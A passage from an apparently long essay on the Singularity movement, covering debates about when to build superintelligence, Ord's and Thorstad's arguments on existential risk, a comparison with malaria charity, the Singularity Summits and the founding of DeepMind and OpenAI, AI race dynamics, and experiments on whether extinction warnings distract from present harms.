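The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, found the "single-minded focus on people alive today" very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped found longtermism. Many replies to the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made the same complaint. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality and probably wiped out humanity. Bostrom answered that he did not claim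 the view was correct. He thought it might be part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can learn something by examining the parts separately.

Jan Kulveit objected that even people alive now want things that a count of their years of life leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and the survival of the world. Bostrom replied that such concerns partly cancel, since people with children may want to wait while people with ageing parents may want to hurry. That is a fair answer about families, but it does not address the wish for humanity to continue, which he left for a separate analysis.

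Another commenter showed how much a modest wish of this kind would lengthen the wait. In Bostrom's model, if the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best choice is to wait eight months, which leaves a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. If people were willing to give up a tenth of those years for the sake of later generations, they would wait 11 years. By then the risk would be about 6 per cent, and they could still expect to live for more than a thousand years.

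The same commenter questioned Bostrom's use of an average. Bostrom's paper allows the risk to be read as the share of people who die, so the simple model treats a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone as no worse than certainly killing 97 per cent of people to give the rest 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, and the first is arguably worse, because it would probably leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He also thought that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to go ahead.

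Other commenters asked about ways to extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that effective treatments for ageing would make a much longer wait reasonable, and he models a sudden fall in the death rate. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is, so his main results leave out what may be the best reason to wait.

### Why now rather than later

A person who puts safety first must still decide when to do the work. Karnofsky asked the Singularity Institute about this in 2011. In July 2014, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave a general answer in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, which described one reason to wait and four reasons to start early.

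The reason to wait is that people are "nearsighted" about time. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may find that engineers build a different kind, that companies would have done the work anyway, or that laws mattered more than research. An hour's work is therefore usually more useful when the danger is close enough to see clearly.

Early work has the advantage when it does one of four things:

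- It changes the direction of later work. Discovering in the first year that a project is studying the wrong problem saves more than discovering it in the tenth.
- It improves the people or organisations that will do the later work, as a university degree does.
- It produces more work later, for example by recruiting people or investing money.
- It begins a sequence of steps that people cannot take at the same time, like the storeys of a skyscraper.

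Ord was least sure of the last of these, because the business examples he knew covered only a couple of years. He thought research on a specific danger might be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as later, while work that recruited people or set a better direction might be worth ten times as much. He mostly advised building up people, skills and money first, and doing most of the specialist research in later decades.

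That advice assumed there was a lot of time. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts. Their median date for a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers, so he placed most of the danger 25 to 35 years ahead. If recruiting makes the supply of work grow by 20 per cent a year, and growth does not level off, one hour of work becomes more than 200 hours over thirty years, but less than an hour and a half over two years.

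Ord's reasoning therefore supports different work today. If superintelligence may arrive within a few years, recruiting has little time to produce results, and researchers can study systems that already help to build their successors instead of guessing what kind of machine they are dealing with. Tasks with several stages, such as passing a law and then training people to enforce it, have to start soonest. Someone who expects the event around 2050 can still follow much of Ord's original advice.

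The same reasoning applies to choosing a career. If a student would need eight years of training to do useful safety research, expecting the decisive events in two years is not a reason to start. She may be able to help sooner with a skill she already has, or she may choose the training in case the early forecasts are wrong.

### When huge stakes decide

The early Singularitarians claimed that this work came before everything else, which requires more than an argument that it was a good time to start. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen discusses how the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue from the value of the future to a claim about duty. They reason that humanity's potential future is vastly greater than its near future, so the best ways of affecting the long-term future are plausibly vastly better than the best ways of helping people soon. When that much is at stake,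 they argue, other moral considerations lose most of their weight.

People accept this pattern of reasoning in ordinary life. A surgeon who has promised to take her daughter to a concert should break the promise if a train crashes and the hospital needs her. But the surgeon knows that there are patients and that she can help them. The argument is less convincing if the chance of a crash is one in a billion, however many passengers the train carries.

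#### Pascal's mugging

This is the weakness behind Pascal's mugging, Yudkowsky's 2007 name for the problem that a stranger can always promise a reward large enough to outweigh your doubts. To apply this to charity, suppose that humanity's future could contain 10²³ lives, the number Bostrom assigned to a single century of a settled supercluster. A donation that raises the chance of that future by one in 10¹⁸ would then save 100,000 lives on average. That donation will almost certainly achieve nothing, yet by this reckoning it is better than one that will certainly save a thousand people.

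One remedy is to ignore any chance below some limit, such as one in a million. This stops the mugger, but it also lets ten million drivers each ignore a one in a million chance of killing a pedestrian, and between them they will kill about ten. Another is to say that value has a ceiling, so that a second galaxy full of happy people adds less than the first. Someone who accepts a ceiling has to explain why the people in the second galaxy matter less. Robin Hanson suggested a third remedy: trust a claim less the more lives it makes depend on one person, because very few people could ever be in that position.

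None of these remedies justifies dismissing a warning that superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster, because that is not a tiny probability. One person's chance of preventing the disaster may still be tiny. Similarly, a voter has perhaps one chance in ten million of deciding a national election, but her vote can still be worth casting because the voters together certainly decide the result and she can estimate her share of the effect. A donor to AI safety should also ask for evidence that all the work together would noticeably reduce the danger, and for some estimate of what her gift adds to it.

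#### Effects that nobody can predict

The second objection is that nobody knows the long-run effects of what they do. Philosophers call this cluelessness. Anyone who delays a stranger by a minute may change which children are born and, eventually, who starts a war. Most such effects are no reason to act differently, since they are as likely to be good as bad. The difficult cases are those where people see reasons on both sides and have no good way to weigh them.

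Work on the Singularity describes many ways that attempts to reduce the danger could backfire. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause could do harm. For example, a pause that comes too early may discredit later ones, research may move to more secretive places, and chips may keep improving so that progress jumps when the pause ends. Binder points out that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk to humanity either. If selfish developers launch as soon as the risk to themselves seems acceptable, better safety techniques may lead them to launch sooner.

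This objection doesn't automatically favour present causes, because saving a child's life also has unpredictable consequences over centuries. The long-run consequences of extinction are easier to reason about than those of most events, since the main one is that there will be no more people. But an action taken to prevent extinction can still make it more likely. Someone who chose between the two causes by multiplying a small effect by 10²³ should worry most about this, because if she is wrong about the direction of the effect, she must multiply the harm by the same number.

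### Whether the danger would ever pass

David Thorstad, who doubts that self-improving machines would bring very rapid growth, has also questioned the value of surviving the present danger. Many people who want to make existential risk the first priority also think the risk is high, but Thorstad argues that a high risk weakens the case for that priority. If humanity faces a great danger every century, surviving one gains little, because another will probably destroy humanity soon afterwards.

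*Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (Ord, 2014) presents a simple model in which reducing existential risk has large but not overwhelming value. A calculation of this kind starts with a constant risk r in each century, which gives humanity an average future of (1 − r)/r centuries. If r is one in six, which is Ord's estimate of the risk by 2100, the average is five centuries. Removing only this century's risk raises it to six. The gain is one century whatever the value of r, so if r were one in a hundred, the average would rise from 99 to 100.

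Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth about six years of civilisation if the risk in each later century stays at one in six. If the later risk falls to one in 10,000 per century, the same cut is worth 10,000 years. Whether the cut has astronomical value therefore depends less on how dangerous the present is than on how safe people can expect to be afterwards.

The time of perils hypothesis is the belief that risk is high now but will soon be very low. Thorstad thinks it is probably false. New technologies have so far brought new ways to destroy civilisation, and people need a reason to expect this to stop.

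The reason they give is often the Singularity, which in these arguments is both the danger that makes the present decisive and the source of the safety needed for a long future. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom expects a superintelligence with the right goals to help people avoid wars and counter new biological weapons, and thinks the danger from other technologies will probably grow without it. One of his readers called AI the most promising way out of an age of acute risk. In Yudkowsky's plan of 2000, the new mind was likewise supposed to protect people from nanotechnology.

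Someone can consistently believe both, but giving the second reason requires evidence for more than an intelligence explosion. It also requires showing that a machine with good goals would keep the risk low for thousands of years, through changes nobody can foresee. A system able to prevent every war and every engineered plague for that long would need enormous power over people, and some of them would regard its rule as a catastrophe. Settling other planets might also make humanity safer, though it would offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence that could follow the settlers.

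Thorstad's argument does not undermine the case for safety that counts only people now alive. That case does not depend on a long future, because each percentage point of extinction risk already means an expected loss of 83 million lives.

### A comparison with malaria

Malaria nets are a useful comparison because their effects have been measured. GiveWell estimates that the best malaria charities save a life for roughly $5,000. At that price, an extra $1 billion would save about 200,000 people, most of them young children. Spending the same amount on AI safety would save as many people now alive, on average, if it cut the chance of everyone dying by 0.0024 percentage points, or about one in 41,500.

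That is a very small cut, but whether a billion dollars could achieve it depends on how likely the catastrophe is and what share of that likelihood the money would remove.

| Chance of catastrophe | Share the money removes | Lives saved on average | Compared with nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 8.3 million | About 40 times as many |
| 1% | 1% | 830,000 | About 4 times as many |
| 10% | 0.01% | 83,000 | Fewer than half as many |
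| 0.1% | 1% | 83,000 | Fewer than half as many |

Counting years of life instead of lives makes only a modest difference. If a child saved from malaria gains 60 years and the average person would lose 40 in a catastrophe, the money has to remove 0.0036 points rather than 0.0024.

Future people can matter much more, but how much depends on Thorstad's question of whether the risk later falls. If it stays at one in six per century, a one-off cut of one percentage point adds an average of six years of civilisation, in which about 800 million people would be born at the present rate. That is about ten times the number of existing people the cut saves. If the risk later falls to one in 10,000 per century, the number of people born is over a trillion, and AI safety would come out ahead in every row of the table.

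A donor who does not want her decision to rest on that last assumption has to estimate the two numbers in the table. Forecasters have published estimates of the first, though they disagree widely. The second is harder to estimate. Researchers have run trials comparing child deaths in villages that got nets and villages that did not. Nobody can run such a trial on the end of the world, so nobody knows whether the next billion dollars would remove 1 per cent of the danger or 0.01 per cent, or would add to it by helping someone build the machine sooner.

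## What the appeal to urgency has done in practice

Work meant to make AI safer may already have helped bring powerful AI closer. DeepMind's founders met their first big investor through a conference that the Singularity Institute helped run, and Elon Musk says he backed OpenAI because he feared what Google might build. The meetings and investments are well documented, but the evidence about motives comes mostly from statements made years later by people with a stake in the matter. Critics also accuse the movement of drawing attention away from harms AI already causes, and researchers have tested part of that claim.

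### The Singularity Summits

The Singularity Summit took place every year from 2006 to 2012. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the Institute founded it with Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel. Tyler Emerson, who ran the Institute at the time, described the first one more modestly in a correction to a blog post, *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, calling it a Stanford event organised by the university's Symbolic Systems Program.

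The 2006 Singularity Summit at Stanford was free and had about 1,800 seats, according to an online listing by michaelroyames (2006). The announcement on the Extropians' mailing list, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, named Nick Bostrom, Eric Drexler and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter among the speakers. Entry cost $50 the next year. In the advertisement, *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, Thiel admitted that AI was taking longer than many people had expected, but said that anyone who thought nothing important was happening was "living in a fantasy". By 2009 a weekend ticket cost $498, and Forbes (2009) counted more than 800 people in the audience.

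The speakers disagreed about how urgent the subject was. In 2007 Ben Goertzel gave a talk called "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try", while the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the Singularity would be a period rather than an event. Yudkowsky presented his three meanings of the word at the same meeting. Later speakers included Gary Marcus, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, none of whom belonged to the movement. Chris Olah spoke in 2012, when he was one of the young people Thiel was paying to work outside university, and later co-founded Anthropic.

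The movement had little money. Forbes reported that Thiel had given the Institute more than $100,000, and a matching offer from the Institute's supporters in 2010–2011 was worth at most $125,000. If all 800 people at the 2009 Summit had paid the full weekend price, ticket sales would have brought in about $400,000 before the Institute paid for the event. These sums would not have paid for much AI research, and the Summit's influence came from the people who met there.

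### How DeepMind's founders reached Thiel

At the Summit in August 2010, Demis Hassabis proposed building AGI by copying the brain's general methods of learning rather than its wiring. His opening slide was the first public use of the name DeepMind. According to Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and the talk was an excuse to get a minute with Thiel, who funded the conference. Shane Legg, who had argued with Yudkowsky two years earlier about whether careful teams could win a race, spoke at the same Summit and became one of Hassabis's two co-founders.

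Hassabis got his minute at a party at Thiel's house. He knew Thiel loved chess, so he talked about the tension between the bishop and the knight, which are worth the same but have different strengths. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023), which retells a *New York Times* report, adds that Thiel met all three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million. Hodson gives a similar sum, £1.4 million of the £2 million the company raised. Jaan Tallinn, the Institute's other wealthy supporter, invested only in later rounds. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he said his fund ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

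The link between the Summit and DeepMind's first funding is therefore solid, but it doesn't show that a warning produced the investment. At the 2009 Summit, Thiel had said he feared a robot uprising less than he feared the Singularity taking too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to prevent economic decline. Of the four demands people have drawn from the Singularity, his view was closest to the demand for speed. Hassabis might have secured the investment just as easily through a Summit devoted entirely to the benefits of AI.

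Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, for $600 million according to Hodson. Fear of AI affected the terms. One of Hodson's anonymous sources described a contract that gave an ethics board control of any AGI DeepMind created, and another said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the contract, so it is unclear how binding it was. The contract did not keep DeepMind out of the commercial race. Google merged the company with its own AI laboratory in 2023 and now relies on it for the Gemini models.

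### Whether the warnings helped to start the race

*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a long *New York Times* article published in December 2023, makes the strongest version of this claim. According to the summary printed above ABS News Service's copy of the article (2023), the people most afraid of AI decided that they should build it, and distrust among them then fed the competition. This is right only if the founders acted out of fear and their companies made AI advance faster than it would have without them.

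The evidence that fear motivated the founding is stronger for OpenAI than for DeepMind. Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page quarrelled about AI in about 2015, and Page called Musk a "speciesist" for preferring human beings to digital minds. R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026) reports that Musk later testified that this exchange helped motivate him to create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Fortune (September 2023) quoted a similar account from Musk, who said that he had kept urging Page to be careful and that Page had been "quite cavalier".

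Musk was suing OpenAI over its turn towards profit when he testified, and it helped his case to describe its beginnings as charitable. But some of the events fit his account. Fortune (2023) reported that he and Sam Altman had seemed to agree about AI at a dinner in 2015, after Google had bought DeepMind. In December 2015 they announced OpenAI as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges, of which Musk eventually gave about $38 million. He also recruited Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's leading scientists, from Google.

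Musk has said that OpenAI turned a "unipolar world", in which DeepMind had about three-quarters of the talent, into a "bipolar" one. He meant this as a defence of OpenAI, because he thought that one company should not control AI. But two companies that each fear the other's success have more reason to hurry than one company without a serious rival, and in 2023 Musk started a third company, xAI.

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, leaves out the "might" and writes that Altman thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize. Altman is a good witness to OpenAI's beginnings,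 since he was there, but not to DeepMind's. When Altman wrote this, Yudkowsky was already calling OpenAI's work a danger to everyone alive, so the compliment may have been partly a taunt.

The rival explanation is that AI was going to be very profitable, so companies would have raced to build it whatever anyone said about the Singularity. In 2013, before it bought DeepMind, Google hired Geoffrey Hinton, whose students had just shown how well large neural networks could recognise pictures. Hodson reports that Page had said early in his career that he built Google solely to found an AI company. According to The Economist's *Google leads in the race to dominate artificial intelligence* (2017), companies completed about $21.3 billion of AI-related mergers and acquisitions over most of 2017, some 26 times as much as in 2015. Hodson puts the return for DeepMind's early investors at 5,000 per cent,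 which would have turned Thiel's £1.4 million into about £70 million.

Commercial returns explain the size of the AI race better than its timing. Google and other large companies had their own chatbots by 2022 but held them back, partly because they feared what the programs might produce in public. They hurried only after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Without OpenAI, another company would probably have released something similar, perhaps a year or two later. Fear of advanced AI helps to explain why OpenAI was founded, but the company could not have built ChatGPT with Musk's $38 million. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and much more afterwards, expecting to sell the results.

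### Why belief creates pressure to be first

The two explanations overlap, because people who expect AI to transform society also expect it to be extremely valuable. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) examine how this belief affects those who hold it. They divide writers on AI into "transformationalists", who believe that continued work on AI will profoundly change society, and sceptics, who doubt it. Strong transformationalists such as Vinge and Kurzweil treat the change as certain, while weaker ones such as Bostrom call it likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is technically possible. Some sceptics also make long-range forecasts but expect slower progress. Others think nobody can usefully forecast so far ahead. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limits his estimates of AI's effects to ten years.

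Fisher and Severini argue that technical knowledge cannot settle this dispute, because it depends on whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead people can forecast, and whether innovation gets easier or harder as technology advances. They think transformationalists carry the heavier burden of proof, but find weak assumptions among the sceptics too. Theodore Modis, a sceptic who fits S-curves to a wide range of trends, expected in 2005 that internet use would level off at about 72 per cent of people, but in the United States it has since passed 90 per cent.

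Fisher and Severini's main point about practice builds on Vinge's argument about competitive advantage. They argue that if enough powerful companies and governments believe AGI is inevitable, competition among them may be what makes it inevitable.

Believing that AGI may come soon can lead companies to spend more on building it first. Suppose a company expects the first builder of AGI to earn $1 trillion and everyone else to earn nothing. For $20 billion, it can raise its chance of being first by ten percentage points, provided that AGI is possible soon. If the company thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it is, the extra spending is worth $5 billion on average, and the company should not spend the money. If it thinks the chance is 50 per cent, the spending is worth $50 billion, and it should. A rival that shares this belief then has to spend more to recover the chance it has lost.

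Fisher and Severini argue this without data on what executives believed when they approved a budget. Belief in AGI also leads to a race only among people who think the winner could control the resulting AI. Warnings can still add to the pressure to race, because a reader can accept that AI will be enormously powerful without accepting that it will be uncontrollable.

### The charge of distraction

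Warnings about AI quickly reached governments. In May 2023, several hundred researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fisher and Severini note that within two weeks UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited it when he proposed new rules for AI. Critics objected that this attention came at the expense of people AI was already harming. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the critics, quotes a *Nature* editorial with the message "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

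*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether such warnings have this effect on the public. They ran between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and those in the second were half American and half British. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups.

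Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows the average change in these ratings after reading about existential risk, compared with the control group.

| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
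| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36* (May) | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42* (May) | +0.11* |

\* Not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk but not consistently less worried about anything else. The only result that supports the charge of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. The correction was needed because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of that many tests would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The fall did not recur in the larger June experiment, where the figures imply that any true fall was probably smaller than about 0.2 points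 on the ten-point scale.

In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Hoes said in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

The experiments cannot show the effect of reading such headlines for years, because participants read five and answered straight away. They also measured worry, and a person can be very worried about both kinds of harm at once. The critics were mainly concerned with money and law, where people have to choose because a foundation cannot spend the same dollar on both and a legislature has limited days for debate.

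The record is mixed on whether warnings about future AI have drawn attention away from its present harms. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. Two days later, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. But at the British government's summit at Bletchley Park that same week, three of the four sessions on risk were about misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and only one was about AI's effects on society. Nobody knows what would have happened if the warnings had been less prominent.

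Both sides can also be right about the same budget. A regulator might have ten people working on AI, all of them on present harms. If warnings of catastrophe led the government to pay for thirty more, twenty to study catastrophic risk and ten to work on present harms, the share of staff working on present harms would fall by half, but their number would double.

Some campaigners have the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction does not hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it has not produced lasting public pressure, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection with their own lives. They found more concern when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. Most of them work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they know the problem well but also have an interest in recommending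 a new kind of message. They wrote before the 2026 arguments about slowing AI down gave the subject far more publicity.

### What believers did with their own lives

Belief in a coming transformation has led people to very different careers. Hassabis took his time before founding an AI company. Charles Matthews, who taught him the board game Go, recalls that Hassabis thought at 20 that certain things had to be in place before he could work on AI at the level he wanted. In 1998 he started a computer games company, which Matthews believes was simply a way to learn to manage people. He closed it in 2005, took a doctorate in neuroscience to learn how the brain stores knowledge, and founded DeepMind in 2010. This would have been a bad plan if he had thought in 1998 that AGI was five years away.

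Yudkowsky started the Singularity Institute at about 20 and has worked on the problem ever since. Nate Soares took a large pay cut in 2014 because the work seemed important and few other people were doing it. Both men say he came to the work more than a decade late compared with Yudkowsky. These sacrifices are good evidence that they are sincere, but not that they are right.

They advise readers to be sensible in other respects. "Living in the shadow of annihilation doesn't have to make you stupid," they write, and they think people can fight the danger and still live fully. But few of their readers could afford to stop saving for retirement, as the two men have. Suppose a 30-year-old woman normally saves $5,000 a year, and her savings grow by 5 per cent a year after inflation. If she stops for ten years because she expects the world to end, and it doesn't, she will have $50,000 more to spend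 in her thirties but about $235,000 less at 67.
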